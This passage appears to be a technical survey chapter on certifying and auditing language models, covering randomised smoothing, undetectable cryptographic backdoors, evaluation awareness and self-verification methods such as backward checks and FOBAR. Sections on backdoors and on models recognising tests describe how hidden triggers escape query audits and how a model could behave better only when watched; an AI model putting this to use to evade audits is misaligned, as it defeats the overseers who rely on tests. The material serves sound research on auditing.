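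These methods work poorly on text. There is nothing halfway between "the child is not allergic to penicillin" and "the child is now allergic to penicillin", and a good model should respond very differently to the two. Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to define an order between texts. A tester could measure distance by counting changed words, but then any two different texts are at least one step apart. If the output is a score between 0 and 1, a bound with a $K$ of 1 excludes nothing. A smaller $K$ would mean that changing a single word could never move the score from 0 to 1, which is false of most capable models and undesirable in many tasks. A tester could instead measure distances between the vectors that models convert words into, but most points between two word vectors correspond to no word that a user could type.

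### Lists of allowed changes

A tester can instead list the changes that shouldn't affect the answer. In a question about a child's dose, "child" could become "kid", while the name of the medicine and the weight stay fixed. The list makes the set of texts finite, so the tester can check them all if the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

Suppose a text has 20 words with four synonyms each. There are 3,121 versions with at most two words replaced, 76,081 with at most three, and about 95 trillion with any number replaced.

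The maximal safe radius of a text is the largest change that is certain to leave its classification the same. Suppose a tester measures change by the number of replaced words. If all 3,121 versions with up to two replacements get the same classification, the radius is at least two. If any version with three replacements gets a different one, the radius is less than three. Huang and colleagues describe a framework that computes lower and upper bounds on this radius for text classifiers, but they say it does not scale to large language models.

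The result holds for only one text, so the tester has to start again with the next question. It also depends on the list of synonyms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, object that nobody fully knows in advance how real inputs will vary. For example, a parent might misspell "weighs", and a list of synonyms wouldn't include the misspelling.

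### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues change the system instead of making assumptions about the model. Their method, randomised smoothing, starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

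The noise follows a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets its size. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The label from $g$ is then certain to stay the same if the input moves by less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

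The proof is easiest with two labels. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud, and if an attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, the cloud moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so $f$ can't treat them completely differently. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even this worst classifier still gives label A to the new cloud with probability

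$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This equals $R$ when there are two labels. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about $f$.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to a black box. The noise limits how fast the output can change. After a suitable transformation, the probability of each label is Lipschitz continuous with constant $1/\sigma$, which the tester knows because they chose $\sigma$.

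The tester still has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the one-sided binomial bound puts $p_A$ at 0.993 or more with 99.9% confidence. For $\sigma=0.5$, this gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies, again all with the same label, increases the radius only to about 1.9.

On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly. For 49% of the images, the label was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier that did best at a radius of 3 certified 12% of the images at that radius, and labelled only 44% correctly without any attack. A change of size 1 could alter a single pixel by its full range, or each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range.

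### Smoothing for text

Normally distributed noise can't be added to a word, so methods for text hide words instead. They make many copies of a sentence, mask a random selection of words in each, classify the copies and take a vote. If an attacker has replaced some words, the attack has no effect on the copies in which all of those words are masked.

Suppose the sentence has $L$ words, of which each copy leaves $v$ visible, and the attacker replaces $k$ words. The probability that at least one replaced word is visible is

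$$\Delta=1-\binom{L-k}{v}\Big/\binom{L}{v}$$

and the vote is certain to stay the same if

$$p_c-\beta\Delta>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $p_c$ is a lower bound on the share of masked copies of the original sentence that get the winning label. The factor $\beta$ accounts for copies in which a replaced word is visible but which did not have the winning label before the replacement. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is always safe.

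With $\beta=1$, masking half of a 20-word sentence certifies nothing, because a single replaced word is visible in half the copies. If the method leaves only two words visible, $\Delta$ for one replaced word falls to 0.1, and the certificate requires only 60% of the copies to agree. A certificate for five replaced words would require about 95%. But the model must then classify the sentence from two words, and few sentences produce that much agreement.

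RanMASK, an earlier method, approximates $\beta$ with $p_c$. This certifies more replacements, but the guarantee is then only as good as the approximation.

Zhang and colleagues make the masked copies easier to classify by asking the language model to fill in the missing words first. When the masks cover too much of the sentence for that, the method deletes them and classifies what is left. This "self-denoising" needs no access to the weights. They tested it with Alpaca on film-review sentiment and news topics. With up to 5% of the words replaced (one word in a 20-word sentence), it certified the correct label for more examples than RanMASK did, by 11.5% on reviews and 26.3% on news. They follow RanMASK's certification procedure, so the caveat about $\beta$ probably applies to their figures too.

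They also attacked the systems directly, with an established program that alters up to 10% of the words. Plain Alpaca's accuracy on reviews fell from 89% to 52%, while the self-denoised version's fell from 90% to 64.5%. The self-denoised version is slower, because every classification requires many masked copies and an extra model call for each copy that needs filling in.

These certificates apply to the whole voting system, not to the model inside it. A company that certifies the smoothed version and then deploys the plain model to save money has no guarantee. The certificate covers only the vote's stability, so a certified vote can still be wrong, which is why the papers report how many labels are both certified and correct. The text version covers replaced words but not inserted ones, because it compares sentences of the same length.

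Voting works for classification because the same few labels keep coming up, but two free-text replies are rarely identical. A tester could have a judge sort the replies into "safe" and "unsafe" and take the vote on those labels. The certificate would then cover the label produced by the model and judge together, not the wording of any reply.

The guarantee might not be desirable for the dosing model. A certificate against any one-word replacement would require the same answer for a child of 18 kg and a patient of 81 kg. A list of harmless substitutions, though incomplete, fits this task better because it can exclude changes to numbers.

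### Backdoors that queries cannot find

So far the model has only been unreliable. A dishonest developer could also build in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret input, the trigger, switches on. Suppose the trigger is one random string of 128 bits, and the model behaves normally without it. The probability that $n$ random queries include it is

$$P(\text{hit})\le\frac{n}{2^{128}}$$

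At a billion queries a second for a hundred years, this is less than one in $10^{20}$. Earlier replies don't narrow the search, because every unsuccessful query gets a normal reply.

However, anyone who sees a fixed password in use can reuse it, and anyone who reads the program may find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid both problems with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check that signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message would take an infeasible amount of computation.

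In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it works as before. The company can then sell rejected applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

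Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no efficient program that can only send queries can tell the altered classifier from the original. Even someone with the full code could not find an input on which the two differ, although they might well notice the signature check.

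The theorem is about classifiers, but the same signature check could be placed in front of a language model. The 1% bound in the hospital's certificate would still hold, because random questions practically never contain a valid signature, but anyone with the key could make the model give whatever dose they wanted.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from people who can read every weight. These rely on stronger assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The developer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show that anyone can do this to a large language model. The key is easy to copy here, because the backdoor is activated by adding the key to the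 input.

A backdoor can also invalidate a robustness claim. Even if a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a dishonest developer could supply one that looks the same but can be fooled by a small change to any input. Averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input protects against such changes, but only up to a size that depends on the noise. An attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed can still fool the classifier, and adding enough noise to stop them may make the classifier useless.

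Outsiders who can only tamper with training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender can learn the rule too by running the same training on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, this argument assumes the defender has the weights and a supply of known triggers, which a hospital with query access lacks.

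### Models that recognise tests

A model without a planted backdoor can also behave differently under test if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement. It asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts was a test; 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest, so models released since then may do better.

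The main measurement from 2025, by Needham and colleagues, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that this was still below a simple human baseline. The two studies used different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress. Separately, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open-weight models detect tests better.

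These scores depend on the method used. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like those conversations looked. Questions that worked well on one model could also understate another model's ability by up to 0.08.

They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Developers therefore also count how often models mention being tested without being asked, but a low count is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and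 Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

Looking inside the model has not solved this problem so far. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which replies contained one.

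For a cleaner test, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on the harmful requests rose to 94.3%. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

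It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed those mentions. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight reasoning models that found at most small effects from adding or removing such mentions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and acting differently are only weakly connected, though it examined behaviour in depth in only one model. Some evaluators already take the risk seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe one who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

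A sampled bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way on test questions as on real ones. Suppose a model recognises a share $s$ of test questions and never fails on those, but fails at a rate $q$ on the rest and in real use. The test then measures $(1-s)q$. If $s$ is 80%, a measured bound of 0.99% allows a failure rate of almost 5% in use, and if $s$ is 100%, the test sets no limit on that rate. This worst case is more plausible for some failures than others. A model that doesn't know the right dose will get it wrong in a test too, but a model that would mislead a user when unobserved could refrain during a test. A test can also overstate the failure rate, if a model deliberately underperforms, or behaves worse because a simulation has no consequences.

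Testers can make tests more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes earlier work that takes real conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and checks that reply. Models showed signs of test awareness about as often in these tests as in ordinary traffic. A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for its own safety tests and finds normal levels in all of them except a jailbreak test. It adds that a model's failure to mention being tested is not evidence that it is unaware. The hospital's plan to draw its wordings from a log of real questions should help for the same reason, as long as nothing else reveals that it is a test.

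### How much access auditors need

Hidden triggers and models' ability to recognise tests both strengthen the case for giving auditors more than query access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Because auditors can't cover the space of inputs, they have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss backdoors and unusual jailbreaks. Auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. When an audit does find a failure, query access does little to help auditors find the cause.

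They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Queries can only produce examples of the model pandering or not pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could try to train a classifier to predict the user's politics from it. If no classifier could do so, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model cannot pander in this way.

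Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. It exposes no trade secrets and lets auditors test a model before release, on situations that have not yet arisen. The same procedure works on different models and still works when a developer changes the architecture. Queries are also easy to repeat. To test a company's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to assemble them and have them assess invented applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences. Cen and Alur write that a black-box audit of an AI system, by contrast, is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is the weakest of their arguments, given the evidence on evaluation awareness, most of it more recent than their paper.

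The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and they expect many audits to need more than queries. But they doubt that auditors usually need to see the whole development process, because an audit tailored to every detail of each system could not be used widely.

They decide how much access is enough by treating an audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. One of their examples is a rule that the worst error over a set of inputs must not exceed some limit, and the regulator's claim has this form. If the law presumes that a model complies, a single wrong dose overturns the presumption, and an auditor can find one with queries. If the developer has to prove compliance instead, successful queries can't prove it, however many there are, unless they cover every input or are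 combined with an assumption like those above. Whether black-box access is adequate therefore depends largely on the presumption.

The table sets out what each kind of access adds, drawing mainly on Casper and colleagues.

| Access | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Queries | Failure rates on a chosen population; attacks written by hand, found by automated search or copied from an open-weight model |
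| Token probabilities | The chance of a harmful answer that sampling never produced; attacks guided by the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings back abilities that safety training suppressed |
| Weights and internal activity | Attacks that compute which change to the input has most effect; which concepts the model represents; a signature check that nobody has disguised |
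| Training data, code and documents | Poisoned or biased data; shortcuts in development; faults that the developer had already found |

Auditors can do most of this without taking the model away. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers but doesn't let anyone copy the weights. For fuller access, auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

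None of these levels would be certain to expose a backdoor hidden in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider checking the training instead. A developer could supply a cryptographic proof that it had run an agreed program on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the client could supply them. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only if the client can specify how to train the model, but a hospital that buys a dosing service is paying for someone else's knowledge of how to do that.

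## How a model scores its own candidate answers

The parent still needs to check whether "180 mg" is the right dose for their child. If the leaflet is not at hand, one option is self-verification, in which the model scores several of its own candidate answers. In the best-known version, a program hides a number from the question and tests whether the model can recover it from the candidate answer. Majority voting only counts how often each answer appears, so self-verification has to choose the correct answer more often than voting does to justify the extra computation.

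### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency. A program sends the same question to the model $m$ times at a temperature above zero and extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each reply. It ignores the reasoning and returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

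where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 60.1% to 78.0%. The lower figure is for a single chain of reasoning at temperature zero.

Voting works when correct chains agree and wrong ones reach different answers. If a model gets a question right only 30% of the time, but no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example. But if one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples therefore can't hold for every question.

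Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the whole reply, adjusted for length. On GSM8K this made almost no difference for Google's PaLM, which scored 74.1% with weighting and 74.4% with the plain vote, because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

### The backward check, step by step

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, developed the method that Huang and colleagues describe in their survey. It resembles checking a subtraction by adding. Their example, which Bhatt (2024), in *Self-Verification Prompting*, explains in more detail, gives Jackie 10 apples and Adam 8, and asks how many more Jackie has. The method has five steps:

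1. The program samples $K$ answers, each with its own chain of reasoning. Here the candidates are 18, from a chain that added the numbers, and 2.
2. The model rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam".
3. The program replaces one number in the original question with X, adds the statement and asks the model for X. If Adam has 8 apples and Jackie has 18 more, X is 26, but the question gave Jackie 10. If Jackie has 2 more, X is 10, which matches. The program then hides Adam's 8 instead. Candidate 18 now leads to −8, and candidate 2 leads to 8.
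4. The program asks each of these questions $P$ times, because the model can also make mistakes while checking, and gives the candidate a point for every match.
5. It returns the candidate with the most points.

Weng and colleagues call this condition masking. They also describe a true-false check, in which the program gives the model all the facts together with the new statement and asks whether they are correct. The score is the number of times the model answers "True".

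Let $F$ be the facts in the question, $f_1,\dots,f_R$ the ones that the program hides in turn, and $f_y$ the statement made from candidate $y$. If $M_p$ is the model's reply on the $p$-th attempt, the two scores are

$$\text{Masking:}\quad S(y)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\big[M_p(F-f_r+f_y)=f_r\big]$$

$$\text{True-false:}\quad S(y)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_p(F+f_y)=\text{True}\big]$$

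The paper's own formula has the two labels the wrong way round, which contradicts its text. Anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

The true-false check works on more questions than masking does, since many common-sense questions contain no number to hide. On arithmetic, masking generally did better. In one of the paper's examples, Tim makes four gallons of lemonade with six lemons each, plus one gallon that is twice as tart, so he needs 36 lemons. When the model judged this answer true or false, it doubled the lemons for all four gallons instead of for one, got 48 and rejected the correct answer. When it had to recover a hidden number, it set up the right equation and solved it. Weng and colleagues think that having a definite target guides the reasoning. Masking is also harder to pass by luck, because a guess between "True" and "False" is right half the time.

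The checks take far more calls to the model than the answers do. Weng and colleagues used $K=5$ and $P=10$. For a question with two numbers and five different candidates, this means 5 calls to produce the answers, 5 to rewrite them and $5\times2\times10=100$ to check them, for a total of 110. The total is lower when samples agree, and would be 47 if the five samples contained only the answers 18 and 2. GSM8K questions contain 3.8 numbers on average, so five different candidates would take about 200 calls.

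### Results on the models of 2022

Weng and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of questions, six of them arithmetic. On GSM8K, the accuracy of code-davinci-002 rose from 60.8% to 65.1%, and the average gain over all eight sets was 2.3 percentage points. This comparison favors the method because the baseline uses a single chain of reasoning, while the method uses five samples and can run a hundred or more checks. Wang and colleagues' voting method reached 78.0% on the same model and questions with 40 calls.

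When Weng and colleagues used their check to choose between the two answers with the most votes, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%, about four more questions out of 1,319. The average gain over voting across the eight datasets was 0.2 points. The check also improved accuracy less when the model wrote short programs to do its arithmetic (from 72.0% to 72.9% on GSM8K). Both voting and programs already remove some of the errors that the check would otherwise catch.

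The method also needs a capable model. An older version, code-davinci-001, solved 13.8% of GSM8K without the check and 13.9% with it. In a comparison of models with 0.4 to 175 billion parameters, the check made small models less accurate, since a model that can't solve the forward problem is unlikely to solve the backward one.

The most direct test of the check uses only the 601 GSM8K problems for which the samples included the right answer and one to four wrong ones. The check chose the right answer in 58.9% of them, compared with about 35.7% for picking a candidate at random and 53.4% for a single chain at temperature zero. The check therefore gives information about which answer is right, but it still chose a wrong one in about two cases out of five. Weng and colleagues don't report how a majority vote over the same samples would have done on these problems, which would have been a harder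 comparison than random choice.

The check did better on two sets of simpler word problems. It chose correctly in 89.0% of such cases on MultiArith and 74.5% on SingleEq, though these figures come from only 73 and 51 problems.

### How the backward check fails

Some numbers in a question have no bearing on the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana earns \$13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. The correct answer is \$169. When the program hid Friday's 9 hours, the model could not work them out from the remaining text, so \$169 scored 0 out of 10. It scored 8 when the program hid Saturday's 10 hours, and its total over all the numbers was 19.

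Hiding every number in turn limits the damage, because a number that no candidate can recover lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. The raw score is still misleading, since 19 points out of a possible 40 looks like a failure. A wrong candidate can even benefit from the irrelevant number. Suppose the model counts Friday as part of the weekend and answers \$286. If it makes the same mistake in the check, it divides 286 by 13, subtracts 10 and 3, and recovers the 9 hours, which it could not do from the correct answer.

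Other numbers affect the answer but can't be recovered exactly from it. A shop that packs eggs in boxes of 12 needs 5 boxes for 50 eggs, but it also needs 5 for any number from 49 to 60. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) object in *SelfCheck* that the method assumes a correct solution always leads back to every fact in the question, and they conclude that it suits only simpler tasks.

The model can also fail a backward question that has a clear answer. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, a boy buys 7 boxes of chocolates, gives away 3 of them and has 16 pieces left. Asked how many pieces were in each box, the model answered 16 instead of 4, which counted against a correct candidate. Repeating the question helps if the mistake is occasional, but not if the model makes it every time.

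A more serious problem arises when the model makes the same mistake in solving the problem and in checking the answer. Suppose a coat costs \$80 after a 20% discount. The original price was \$100, but a model might add 20% to \$80 and answer \$96. To check this answer, the program hides the \$80 and prompts the model for the price of a \$96 coat after a 20% discount. If the model calculates correctly, it gets $96\times0.8=76.80$, and the mismatch exposes the error. But if it treats taking off 20% as the reverse of adding 20%, it divides by 1.2 and gets exactly \$80. The wrong answer then passes, while the right one fails because $100/1.2$ is about 83.33. Ten repetitions could give the wrong candidate ten points and the right one none.

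Hiding the 20% instead would not help if the model calculates the discount as a share of the final price. The drop from \$96 to \$80 is 20% of \$80, so the wrong candidate passes again, while the correct one gives a discount of 25%.

The parent's question is especially vulnerable to this because the answer depends on a fact in the leaflet, not in the question. A model that wrongly recalls the dose as 15 mg per kilogram would answer 270 mg for an 18 kg child. If it were then asked the weight of a child who needs 270 mg, it would divide by 15 and get the original 18 kg.

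### Combining votes with backward checks

In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) made two changes to the method. One was to drop the rewriting step, which can introduce errors. In one example, a class has 50 students, of whom 10 like baking and 5 like basketball. The rest like music or video games, and twice as many like music as like basketball. The correct number for video games is 25. When the model rewrote the question as a statement, it wrote that twice as many students like *video games* as like basketball, which contradicts the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues instead replace the hidden number with x, leave the rest of the question as it is, and add a fixed sentence that asks for the value of x if the answer is 25.

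The second change was to keep the votes. Their method, FOBAR, samples $M_F$ answers and gives each different candidate $c$ a vote share $V_c$. It then hides each number in turn, asks each backward question $M_B$ times and counts the matches $Z_c$. The candidate's share of all matches is

$$B_c=\frac{Z_c+\epsilon}{\sum_{c'}(Z_{c'}+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final score is

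$$S_c\propto V_c^{\,\alpha}\,B_c^{\,1-\alpha}$$

and the program returns the candidate with the highest $S_c$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives a plain majority vote, and setting it to 0 uses only the backward checks. Jiang and colleagues used 0.5, which makes the score proportional to the square root of $V_c B_c$.

In one example, the model must find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The correct answer is 21, but only 16 of 40 samples gave it, while the other 24 gave 23, the middle number. The program then hid the 69 and asked the model to recover it from each answer. Starting from 21, the model got 69 in all ten attempts ($21+23+25$). Starting from 23, it got 75 every time. The correct answer's share of the samples is 0.4 and its recovery rate is 1, so it scores $\sqrt{0.4\times1}\approx0.63$, while the more common wrong answer scores almost zero.

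Votes can also correct a mistaken backward check. When asked how much money 15 dimes and 4 dimes make, the model answered 1.9 (dollars) in 70% of samples and 190 in the rest. The backward check scored 190 slightly higher, 57% to 43%, perhaps because a sum in cents is easier to divide by ten. Combining the votes with the check put 1.9 ahead, 57% to 43%.

$B_c$ compares the candidates only with each other, so it doesn't measure how well any of them did. If one candidate gets a single lucky match and the others get none, its share is close to 100%.

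Jiang and colleagues compared their method, FOBAR, with majority voting and with Weng and colleagues' method, using the same number of samples for all three. Weng and colleagues' method re-ranked the two answers with the most votes and used as many backward checks per question as FOBAR. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
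|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 55.8 | 77.2 | 93.4 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 81.9 | 94.8 |
| Weng and colleagues | 59.8 | 74.9 | 93.7 |
| FOBAR | 70.8 | 85.1 | 95.4 |

In this test, the original method did worse than the vote on all three models, and worse than a single chain on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weng and colleagues had found a small gain over the vote. Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and ran each experiment only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Neither result gives much reason to use the original method instead of a vote.

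The original method's weakness seems to come more from how it builds backward questions than from the use of backward questions. With Jiang and colleagues' wording, backward checks alone averaged 82.1% accuracy over six sets of questions on text-davinci-003, slightly above the vote's 81.4%, while the original method averaged 75.8%. With a different prompt, whose worked examples had more steps, backward checks alone scored below the vote (81.3% against 83.2%). Combining backward checks with the vote gave the highest accuracy with both prompts.

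The gain from FOBAR shrinks as the model improves. With GPT-4, it was 0.6 points over the vote on GSM8K, or about eight problems. The gain was small partly because GPT-4 already solved nearly all of GSM8K, so the benchmark can't show what backward checks would add on harder problems.

The checks also separate correct candidates from wrong ones less clearly than the example with odd numbers suggests. Across the six sets, the model recovered hidden numbers about twice as often from correct candidates as from wrong ones, so wrong candidates still passed many checks.

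For questions without numbers, Jiang and colleagues hid a word and offered two options for the gap. This worked for puzzles about the letters in words, but they left common-sense questions to future work because it is harder to tell which word to hide in them. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) instead trains a second model to estimate how likely the solver's reasoning is, given the full question and the answer.

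### Checking one step at a time

A backward check tests only the final answer, and a wrong chain of reasoning can still end in the right number. SelfCheck, a method by Miao and colleagues, examines the reasoning instead. Simply showing the model its solution and asking whether it is correct hardly works. Miao and colleagues cite an earlier test on GSM8K in which GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of both correct and wrong solutions, so its verdicts gave no information about which were correct.

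SelfCheck makes the model redo each step without seeing the original. For every step, it uses four separate calls:

1. The model describes in one sentence what the step is trying to do.
2. It picks out the facts and earlier steps that the step depends on.
3. It carries out the described task from those facts alone.
4. It compares the new result with the original step, and replies that the new result supports it, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

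In one example, the model must find the area of a circle and has correctly derived its equation, $6x=x^2+y^2$. In the next step, it completes the square and gets a radius of 3/2. When the model redoes this step from the equation alone, it gets a radius of 3, so the comparison shows a contradiction. The original error would have made the area a quarter of its correct value.

The program turns these results into a weight for the whole solution. If $n_-$ steps have a contradiction and $n_0$ have an unrelated result, the weight is

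$$w=\frac{2}{1+e^{\,n_-+0.3\,n_0}}$$

A solution with no failed checks has a weight of 1, one contradiction reduces it to 0.54, and two reduce it to 0.24. Steps that pass add nothing, because otherwise solutions would score higher just for being longer. The program then takes a weighted vote, adding up the weights of the solutions that give each answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give one answer but each has a contradiction, their total is 1.61, so the program instead chooses an answer given by two solutions with no failed checks, whose total is 2.

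Miao and colleagues tested SelfCheck with two solutions per question. A vote between two different answers can only pick at random, so the check can affect accuracy only when exactly one of the two is correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 checking its own work raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.3%, which means it chose correctly in about 61% of those cases. The figure was about 70% on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

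GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K did not improve when it checked its own solutions (87.1% before and 86.9% after). When the weaker GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions, accuracy rose to 88.1%. Miao and colleagues suggest that two different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, but only about 41 questions in this test had one right and one wrong solution, so a few lucky choices could account for much of the difference. On the two harder sets, checking its own solutions improved GPT-4's accuracy by 2.6 points on MathQA and 3.4 on competition problems.

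It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from redoing the step. On 100 MathQA questions, SelfCheck's verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong solutions) of 66.7%. Asking about the whole solution at once gave 55.0%, barely better than guessing. But a version that collected the relevant facts and then asked the model directly for errors, with one worked example, reached 64.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model a small task with the right information.

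### Separate questions about facts

Many answers contain no numbers to hide or steps to redo. For these, *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for the model to check the facts in a single draft. The model writes the draft, plans questions that would test its claims, answers them and writes a corrected version. In the paper's example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a question about where Clinton was born, answers Chicago and removes her name.

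Self-verification works because models often know a fact that they get wrong in a longer answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but when asked separate questions about those names, it answered about 70% correctly.

The model answers the checking questions better when it can't see the draft, since it tends to repeat claims already in its prompt. When it planned and answered the questions in one step, with the draft visible, 29% of the names in its final lists were correct. Answering them in a new prompt without the draft raised this to 36%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also hides the draft, in a version with two to four questions, each in its own prompt.

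Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, 22% of names were correct after questions like "Where was this person born?" and 19% after questions that stated the claim and asked whether it was true. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that the model tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was right. The difference is small, but it fits Weng and colleagues' finding that hiding a number works better than a true-false check.

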